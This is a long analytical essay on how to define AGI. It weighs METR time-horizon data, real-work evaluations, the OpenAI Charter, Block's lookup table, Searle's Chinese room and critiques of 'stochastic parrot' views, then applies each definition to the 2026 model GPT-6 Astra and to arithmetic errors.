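Nobody has tested a model on most of the work in an economy. The most systematic evidence on part of it comes from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve for each model:

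chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both t and h measure human working time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

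An employer would seldom keep a worker who failed half the time. To find the horizon for a higher success rate p, METR rearranges the formula:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 per cent, the term in brackets is 1/4. In a March analysis, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent but only a little over one hour at 80 per cent, which implies a β of about 0.6. At 99 per cent, the same curve would give roughly 20 seconds. METR does not publish horizons that high, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and the curve is least trustworthy there. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to a factor of two, which narrows the gap between them. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours and the same slope as Opus 4.6 would have an 80 per cent horizon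 of a little under three hours.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

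### From test tasks to real work

METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that a model could do every job. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than people who know it well. The tasks are mostly about software. They also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade.

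The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's own research is a better test of real work, although it is still one company and one kind of job. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex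 code for running models.

OpenAI's agents succeeded just under half the time on tasks of about three hours, while the best public model METR tested succeeded half the time on tasks of 27 hours. The two studies used different models, but most of the reasons METR gives would lead us to expect a large gap in this direction.

The gap also remains at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam's ratios imply that, at 80 per cent success, the horizon on real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible, because a curve with Opus 4.6's slope that passes through 46 per cent at three hours reaches 80 per cent at about 14 minutes. Naam's most dramatic comparison, in which the forecast is 133 times OpenAI's figure, is less fair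 to the forecasters because it compares the best model anywhere with the models OpenAI was using. When Naam compares like with like, the ratio is 33. That is still large, though some of the tasks people gave the agents may have been impossible, a criticism Naam discusses in an addendum.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Other employers may be easier to satisfy, and a model that falls short on a whole task can still save a person most of the effort. But the Charter requires systems to outperform people at most work, and on this evidence the best models do not yet match the staff of one research organisation.

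### Ability without a job

A system might be able to do a job long before anyone lets it. Firms have to reorganise, customers have to trust the results, and the law may require a human signature. Suppose two countries have the same model, and only one allows it to approve loans. It would be strange to call the model more intelligent in that country. The definition therefore makes sense only if it concerns the work a system could do, in which case slow adoption is not evidence against AGI.

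This reply weakens the case for measuring work. The consequences that make work worth measuring and the employment figures that would make the definition easy to check both depend on what machines actually do. To find out what a system could do, we need trials like Epoch's for thousands of occupations.

People can also adopt a technology that doesn't match human abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis notes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so he thinks comparisons with human ability may be irrelevant to predicting how useful a system will be. For example, a panel of buttons replaced lift operators, though the buttons aren't intelligent. A count of jobs taken over by machines would include many such cases.

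The other objection is that people who are retired or too ill to work are still intelligent. A defender can again answer that ability is what counts, and that a retired engineer could still do engineering. But this does not make the Charter a good definition of general intelligence, because no individual can do most economically valuable work, just as no individual can match the composite of all experts that Chen and colleagues rejected as a standard. The Charter sets a standard for replacing a workforce, and a system could fall far short of it and still be generally intelligent.

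Systems might also meet the standard without being generally intelligent. The Charter's definition uses the plural "systems", so ten thousand narrow programs, each excellent at one occupation and useless at the rest, could together outperform people at most work. Nilsson's preference for a single system that can learn any job avoids this problem, but only by adding a learning requirement to what was supposed to be a measure of work.

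## The case for requiring the right inner process

Testers can observe from outside how broad a system's abilities are, how fast it learns and what work it can do. Some philosophers think such evidence can never settle whether the system is intelligent, because the system might produce the same results by a method that involves no intelligence.

Suppose a man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. When the first grandmaster moves, Jones makes the same move against the second. He then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and so on. He found the trick in a comic book. Once we know his method, we can't infer anything from these games about how well Jones thinks.

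The philosopher Ned Block used this example in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to defend what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

### Block's lookup table

Block wanted to refute the best version of the idea that intelligence consists in behaviour. The crudest version counts a machine as intelligent if it passes the Turing test, but whether it passes depends on how gullible the judges are. A program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

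Block therefore dropped the judge. His improved version defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He wrote "capacity" so that the definition would include people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. He then described a machine that meets the definition.

1. The number of different conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite.
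2. A huge team of programmers lists all of these conversations in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies in character, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
4. The judge types again. The machine finds the conversations that match everything so far, picks one and types the next sentence. It does this until the hour is up.

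Philosophers usually call such a machine a lookup table. It has a sensible reply to anything the judge types, so it has the capacity the definition requires. But it only compares strings of letters and copies one out. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the only intelligence it shows is its programmers'. If he is right, the capacity to behave sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

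One objection is that requiring the right inner process is prejudice against minds unlike ours. Block replies that if Martians behaved just as people do but processed information very differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes at least one kind of processing, a very simple search through a vast store, and does not require a system to think as people do.

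Another objection is that every machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that if engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. Nobody typed a language model's replies into it, so Block's argument does not automatically apply to one. People did write most of the text it learned from, which invites a comparison with Jones, but a lookup table is unintelligent because it does so little processing, not because people wrote its contents. Block adds in a footnote that a table that came into existence by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent.

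The machine is also far too big to build. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, so there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing a single reply to each remark the judge could make at each point would make the machine smaller, but it would still need 10⁹⁰ replies for the judge's sixth remark, and the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good answer to anyone offering a definition of intelligence, because a definition should hold for imaginary cases as well as real ones.

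The same arithmetic shows that no real language model is a complete lookup table. A trillion stored numbers cannot contain 10⁹⁰ replies, so a model that replies sensibly in unfamiliar conversations must construct most of its replies in some other way. That method might still be unimpressive. Block suggests that a small table combined with some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening during long tests. A thought experiment cannot settle whether a language model is anything like this hybrid, so we have to examine the model itself.

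Some defenders of the behavioural definition have tried to rescue it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding a requirement that the system produce its replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block pointed out that this concedes his main claim, since it is a condition on the inner process. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. That is hard to maintain if every reply is one that a sensible person might have given.

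### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) makes a much broader claim, that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out others as the rules direct, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, with no idea what any of it means. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also handles symbols according to rules.

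A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book, and not to the man. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

If Searle is right, no discovery about how language models work could show that they understand anything, because anything researchers found would still be a program. Block, by contrast, thinks that some systems made of symbol-handling parts are intelligent. He also warns that people's intuitions about such cases change too easily with the description to support an argument on their own. This is a serious weakness in Searle's case, which relies heavily on our intuition about a man following a book of instructions. Block's lookup table argument also relies on intuition, but he can at least identify the machine's flaw, which is that it does almost no processing.

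The *Nature* commentary does not address Searle directly. Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous, noted that the commentary credits a system with a world model if the system can predict what would happen in different circumstances. The man in Searle's Chinese room could answer questions of that kind without understanding them.

### Knowing where the answers came from

Tim Maudlin uses the lookup table to reject behaviour as a definition of intelligence, but most of his argument is about evidence. When we decide that other people are intelligent, he says, we look for the best explanation of everything we know about them, including that they have human brains and aren't reading the answers from a phone. Chen and colleagues think it is unfair to apply a different standard to machines, but Maudlin thinks it would be bad reasoning to ignore a machine's origin.

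The rule for updating odds shows why he has a point:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if intelligent / chance of the evidence if not)

Suppose an intelligent speaker would give a certain set of good answers 90 per cent of the time, and an unaided person with no intelligence would give them 0.1 per cent of the time. Getting those answers from a person multiplies the odds that the person is intelligent by 900. But a machine built from a vast collection of human writing might give the same answers 60 per cent of the time without any intelligence, so the answers would multiply the odds that the machine is intelligent by only 1.5.

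These numbers are invented, and the 60 per cent would vary greatly by task. It might be reasonable for exam questions whose answers are all over the internet, but far too high for a problem that nobody had solved before. So Maudlin is right that origin affects the weight of the evidence, but that doesn't show the evidence is weak in every case. To show that, he would need to know how often an unintelligent system could do the hardest things that language models now do.

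Another reader asked Maudlin whether any performance alone could persuade him that a system is intelligent. He said no, and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs "need not be bigger than the visible universe". They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which the two sides dispute.

Maudlin also goes further than Block by defining intelligence as producing the outputs in ways "appropriately similar" to ours. Block's Martians might not meet that requirement. No one can apply the requirement to a language model without first saying which similarities matter.

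Edward Feser objects to the commentary on the grounds that the features a thing usually has are not its essence. Gold is usually yellow and shiny, but so is pyrite, and what makes something gold is the kind of atom it contains. In the same way, good conversation and problem-solving may usually accompany intelligence without being what intelligence is. Chen and colleagues call intelligence "a functional property", meaning that it depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Block's machine is a problem for them if "what a system does" covers only its replies, but less of a problem if it also covers the steps that produce them, because the machine takes so few steps.

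Feser's distinction is sound, but it can't show by itself that a model lacks intelligence. Chemists can test whether a yellow rock is gold because they know what gold is made of. A critic who wants to test a language model in the same way has to say what the essence of intelligence is, and then find out whether the model has it.

### Does the known mechanism explain everything?

Vannacci sees no need to credit language models with intelligence, because he thinks text prediction already explains what they do. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever criticise arguments of this kind in *Going Whole Hog* (2025).

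They first respond to the popular claim that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" by arguing that a true description of what something is made of, or how it works, doesn't rule out other true descriptions. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but not just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is a piece of woven cotton and linen, and it is also worth a hundred dollars.

A more careful critic might say that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever ask what "everything" includes. If it includes understanding a question, the critic has explained the model's understanding instead of showing that it has none. If it doesn't, the critic has assumed that the model lacks understanding, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

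Vannacci can avoid this dilemma by starting from the words the model produces, which both sides accept, and arguing that we can explain them without mentioning understanding. Preferring the simpler explanation isn't circular. But "it predicts text" is too general to be that explanation. If a model solves an unfamiliar problem by representing its parts and working out how they are related, that reasoning is part of how it predicts text, not an alternative explanation. Vannacci therefore needs a finding about what happens inside a model between the question and the answer.

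Cappelen and Dever's own argument also has a gap. They say we can observe that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. An observer would say the same about Block's lookup table, which would also answer "Paris". Such observations are a fair starting point, but they cannot outweigh good evidence about how the answer was produced.

### Pigeons and news ratings

Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw on a warning from psychology that very different processes can lead to similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this does not show that the pigeons could think abstractly or reason flexibly outside the task.

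It doesn't, but that is because sorting photographs is only one task. If a pigeon could also describe the photographs, count the people in them and switch to a new sorting rule after hearing it once, we would think differently about its abilities. The example is a good argument against relying on a narrow test, but a weaker one against Chen and colleagues, who ask for competence across many domains.

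In the news-rating study, which is closer to the dispute, the models' ratings often matched people's but rested on different criteria. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this "epistemia", meaning that plausible wording replaces a real assessment of the evidence. The models' criteria were worse because they led to confidence that the evidence didn't justify. Using different criteria is not a fault in itself, since two doctors can reach the same correct diagnosis from different signs.

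But that overconfidence was visible in the models' answers, so a well-chosen set of questions can reveal a good deal about the process behind the answers, even if matching answers reveal little.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related worry from the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest. They call AI systems "decoys", because psychologists may take success at a task as evidence that a system thinks like a person. This is a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for human minds, but the models could still be intelligent in some other way, as Block's Martians are.

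### Parrots and prediction

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", by which they meant systems that put words together by probability without regard to meaning. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay that opposes such descriptions, lists several others: that the models only match patterns, rephrase material from the web, or retrieve answers from a massive lookup table. These are separate claims about what happens inside a model. The size calculation, for example, rules out a complete lookup table but not shallow pattern matching.

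*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes this argument more carefully. People who see smoke infer that there is a real fire, whereas a language model that reads "smoke" often produces "fire" because the two words frequently occur together in its training text. The paper accepts that the result can resemble reasoning, since the text contains patterns of human reasoning, but it calls the model's inference purely statistical.

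A program that only counted which words occur together would write "fire" even after reading that the smoke came from a machine at a rock concert. Language models take the rest of the passage into account. Their output is statistical in that it consists of probabilities for the next word, but they might calculate those probabilities using simple associations, something much more like reasoning, or a mixture of the two.

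Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that a simple training goal does not imply a simple system. If it did, they say, people would be "just next-child producers", since evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. Yet evolution produced brains that can do geometry. A simple goal can lead to complicated machinery if the machinery helps to achieve it, and following a proof is a good way to predict its last line. Hussain and colleagues add that the later stages of training have other goals, so models have often learned from more than predicting text.

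They reply similarly to the charge that models merely memorise. A critic would have to show how much a model relies on memory and why doing so is incompatible with thinking, given that people do better on reasoning tests after practice.

They refute the idea that "it only predicts the next word" is enough to end the discussion, but they do not try to prove that language models think, and they acknowledge that evolution may have been more likely than text prediction to produce thought. They also exempt arguments, like Searle's, that at least specify what the models are supposed to lack. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that the examples or instructions in a prompt direct what a model draws from its training, which is more than parroting but less than human-like reasoning.

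Several commenters at Leiter Reports put the parrot objection in terms of interpolation (filling in the space between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). One said that a language model could easily write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, because it has examples of both. He saw no reason to expect it to produce original proofs, but models have since helped to prove new results.

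The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is also hard to apply, as another commenter explained. Suppose a system has seen 99 examples, each described by one number. There is a 98 per cent chance that the next example will fall between the lowest and the highest so far. If each example instead consists of 1,000 unrelated numbers, the chance that all of them fall within the earlier ranges is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 600 million. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so by this standard nearly every new sentence would require extrapolation. Those numbers are related to one another, however, which makes the true chance higher and much harder to calculate. Critics who say that models "only interpolate" need to explain what that means for text before anyone can check the claim.

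### What a better test can settle

Some of these objections include a prediction that language models will fail. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call these empirical criticisms. They quote the linguist Noam Chomsky, who wrote that the way the models work gives them "ineradicable defects" and limits what they can do. This claim becomes less plausible with each new success of the models.

Chen and colleagues have critics like these in mind when they complain of "hypotheses that retreat before each new success", which they call a dogmatic commitment to scepticism. The complaint is fair to someone who predicts one failure after another and never reconsiders. It doesn't apply to Block and Searle, who never predicted any failure. Their imaginary systems give excellent answers from the start, so new successes don't force them to revise their arguments.

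Block's objection is prescriptive because it concerns how a system works rather than how well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's proposal to improve the test does not answer the objection, because a lookup table could in principle pass any test of a fixed length. The proposal is much better as practical advice. Any table that had to fit in the actual universe would run out of room within a few exchanges, so a long conversation with unpredictable questions is enough to rule it out. Testers can also expose other shortcuts, for instance by rewording a question or removing the information needed to answer it.

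Testers can never be sure they have excluded every unintelligent method, because nobody has a complete list. This is a good reason to examine the inside of a model as well as its answers, but doing so requires knowing what to look for. Block, who thought that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, admitted he could not say exactly what that meant.

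## One model judged by each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four days, the company's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and the head of Nvidia announced that AGI was here. This section applies each definition to that model. The facts stay the same, so different verdicts must come from the definitions or from gaps in the evidence.

### What people said in September

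Greg Brockman was more cautious than the headlines about him. He told reporters at the launch that people might one day date AGI's creation to about now, and perhaps to Astra, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Android Authority quotes him as saying "we're there", but notes that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI. When asked at the briefing whether the company was making a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

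Before the launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, treats Brockman's remarks as a historical claim. Astra may have begun an era, just as the first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. That is a fair reading, but it makes the claim very hard to test now.

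Jensen Huang was less guarded, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more chips (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. According to Fortune (2026), Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false. Marcus's stronger complaint, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, was that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

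Huang had made the claim once before, that time with a definition. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Fortune notes that few AI researchers accept this definition, which is narrower than most. If AGI already existed in March, it did not arrive with Astra, so Huang's two statements are consistent only if he meant different things by "AGI".

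Marcus (2026) was kinder about the model than about Huang's post, writing in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it looked impressive and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He expected it to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage as a standard for AGI. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that Marcus helped write the ten-domain test of AGI and then switched to a list that partly describes superintelligence. But the ten-domain test could not have supported Huang's post either, because Marcus and his co-authors have published no scores for Astra.

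Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such gaps would count against Astra only if general intelligence requires a full range of abilities. Someone who thinks broad competence is enough could agree with his prediction and still call Astra generally intelligent.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it against. That is a good reason not to give a single verdict, but we can still give one for each definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested that it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with that description but thought the term still mattered to OpenAI,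 because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### What testers had measured

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra itself had taken ARC-AGI-3 and a long list of other benchmarks. These are some of the results from OpenAI's launch announcement, in per cent except for the last row:

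| Benchmark | Subject | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6 | 83.0 | 90.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96.0 | 94.6 | 93.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer software | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 64.6 | 22.4 | 52.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks on a computer | 59.3 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
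| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed commands | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 57.2 | not given | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

OpenAI took the best score from several reasoning settings. The table gives no human scores, so it does not show that Astra compares less well with people at professional work than at using software. AutomationBench may just be a harder test.

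Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, the strongest known result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the proposed tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This may be too easy for a language model, because its designers can seldom explain why it gave a particular answer, even an ordinary one.

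Other tests on the society's list require a robot or a long trial. They include making coffee in a stranger's home, studying at a university and doing a range of ordinary jobs. OpenAI's announcement reports no results for any of these.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as more capable than Astra. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer can check, and verified it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with the discovery. General intelligence is supposed to belong to a single system, so the abilities of different models should not be added together, but Astra's own work on checking the proof does count.

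Results from earlier models also require some caution, but less than results from stronger models, whose success is little evidence about a weaker one. A new model can usually do what its predecessor did. The imitation game could be an exception, because a developer might train a later model to be more open about being a machine.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a framework from 2023, replaces a single threshold with two separate questions: how wide a range of tasks a system can do, and how well it does them compared with people. It has five levels of performance:

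- Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A chess engine is superhuman but narrow. To be rated at a given level as a general system, a model has to reach that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Suppose testers choose ten tasks, and a model is expert at four, competent at three and emerging at three. It counts as a Competent AGI because it is at least competent at seven tasks, but it is expert at too few to count as an Expert AGI. DeepMind's researchers rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging.

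Astra is at least Emerging, and its work on prime numbers suggests that in mathematics it is well above the median skilled adult. Its overall level is harder to determine because few of its results come with scores from skilled adults. ARC Prize tested about 500 people on its games, but they were members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The choice of tasks also matters. A tester who chose mathematics, science questions and short programming problems would probably rate Astra higher than one who chose weeks-long office projects.

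### The verdicts

This table applies the main definitions to Astra. The last column gives the assumption or unsettled question that each verdict depends on.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Passing as a person in typed conversation | An earlier model, GPT-4.5, passed | Untested | Whether an earlier model's result carries over |
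| Broad competence (Chen and colleagues) | Breadth and depth like those of an individual person | Strong results in mathematics, science, programming and computer use | Met | Strengths can make up for gaps, and behaviour is good evidence |
| Competent AGI (Levels of AGI) | Matching the median skilled adult on most mental tasks | Few comparisons with skilled adults | Untested | Which tasks count |
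| Full ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks in all ten domains | No published profile; lasting memory depends on saved notes | Not met | Saved notes are not memory |
| Efficient learning (ARC Prize) | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Fewer moves than people in unfamiliar games | Partly met | How far small games represent other skills |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | High reward across all environments a computer could simulate | No measurement | Untested | Where to set a pass mark, since the formula has none |
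| Work done (OpenAI's Charter) | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Mixed scores on office work; no body | Not met | Doing parts of a job faster or more cheaply is not enough |
| Inner process (Block) | Sufficiently rich processing | Far too small to be a complete lookup table | Partly met | How much richness is enough |
| Inner process (Searle) | More than running a program | Astra is a program | Not met | Running a program never produces understanding |

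Broad competence is the definition Astra meets most clearly, but earlier models met it too. Chen and colleagues reached that conclusion in February 2026, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in 2023. In OpenAI's own table, three Claude models score higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. So someone who defines AGI as broad competence can agree with Huang that AGI is here, but has no reason to think it arrived in September.

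Brockman chose this moment because of computer use, which Fortune reports he regards as a possible start of the AGI era. Before models could operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, engineers had to write a separate connector for each piece of software, and some software allowed no connection. A model that uses a computer as people do can in principle work with almost any program. This is a gain in breadth, but it came gradually. Anthropic released an early version of computer use in 2024, and Astra scored only about seven points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld. Speed improved more, with Astra taking about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, compared with about 75 for Sol.

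The verdict on the full ability profile depends on what counts as memory. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search its earlier messages when the notes lack something. It also scored 96.3 per cent on the longest version of a test of finding the right one of eight similar items in a very long conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat both abilities as workarounds, so Astra would get no points for storing long-term memories and could not reach 100. If saved notes do count as memory, it is untested whether Astra meets the definition.

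OpenAI's own figures suggest that Astra does not meet the Charter's definition. It scored 40.9 per cent on the company's internal data science tasks and 63.9 per cent on its database migration tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work is missing from the launch results. Astra still falls short if manual work is excluded, because even the later GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did not meet what Epoch AI expects of an employee. Rebecca Johnson asks why economic value should set the threshold when it leaves out care and ethical judgement, among other things. Her question is a reason to choose a different definition, but it does not affect whether Astra meets this one.

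For those who think intelligence requires the right inner process, the most interesting evidence is the notes Astra wrote while playing the ARC games. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. He also said that the key question was how robust this ability is, and that outsiders know little about how the system works. The notes are good evidence that Astra did not win by trying moves at random, but they are part of its output and don't show what kind of processing produced them.

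## Whether arithmetic errors disqualify a language model

In Turing's sample dialogue of 1950, the witness adds 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds would produce this error. Turing does not comment on the mistake or say whether the witness is a person or a machine. Later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

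Critics point to language models' arithmetic mistakes and ask how a system that gets a child's homework wrong could be intelligent.

### Why sums became a test

Addition is a good test because its rule is short. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) lists everything that can happen in one column: there is a carry or there isn't, and the top and bottom places each hold one of ten digits or a blank, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 cases. Anyone who knows the answer to each case can add numbers of any length by working from right to left. Memorising whole sums would not work, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers. A system that adds short numbers well and long ones badly may have learned many sums without learning the rule.

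Turing separated two kinds of machine error. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine do something its designers did not intend. In an error of conclusion, the machine works properly but types something false. One of his examples is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, which is bound to give wrong results occasionally. A language model's wrong sums are normally errors of conclusion, because the chips run the network correctly. These errors are therefore evidence about the method the model has learned, unlike errors caused by a hardware fault. Some may be due to chance, though, because the program picks each word partly at random.

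### From two digits to a thousand

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few worked examples and asked it to answer without written working. It got every two-digit addition right, but 80 per cent of three-digit additions, 26 per cent of four-digit ones and 9 per cent of five-digit ones. Its errors often came from not carrying a digit.

A sum counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong, which can make occasional slips look like ignorance. For example, someone who gets 99 columns in every 100 right will get about 95 per cent of five-column sums right, but only about 37 per cent of hundred-column sums. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, which found that models' arithmetic seems to improve suddenly as they grow, but that the improvement looks gradual if testers include shorter numbers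 and give partial credit for correct digits.

Slips don't explain GPT-3's results, however. It got 80 per cent of three-digit sums right. If its errors were independent slips, it was adding about 93 per cent of columns correctly and should have got nearly 70 per cent of five-digit sums right. It got only 9 per cent, so it had probably not learned a rule that works at every length.

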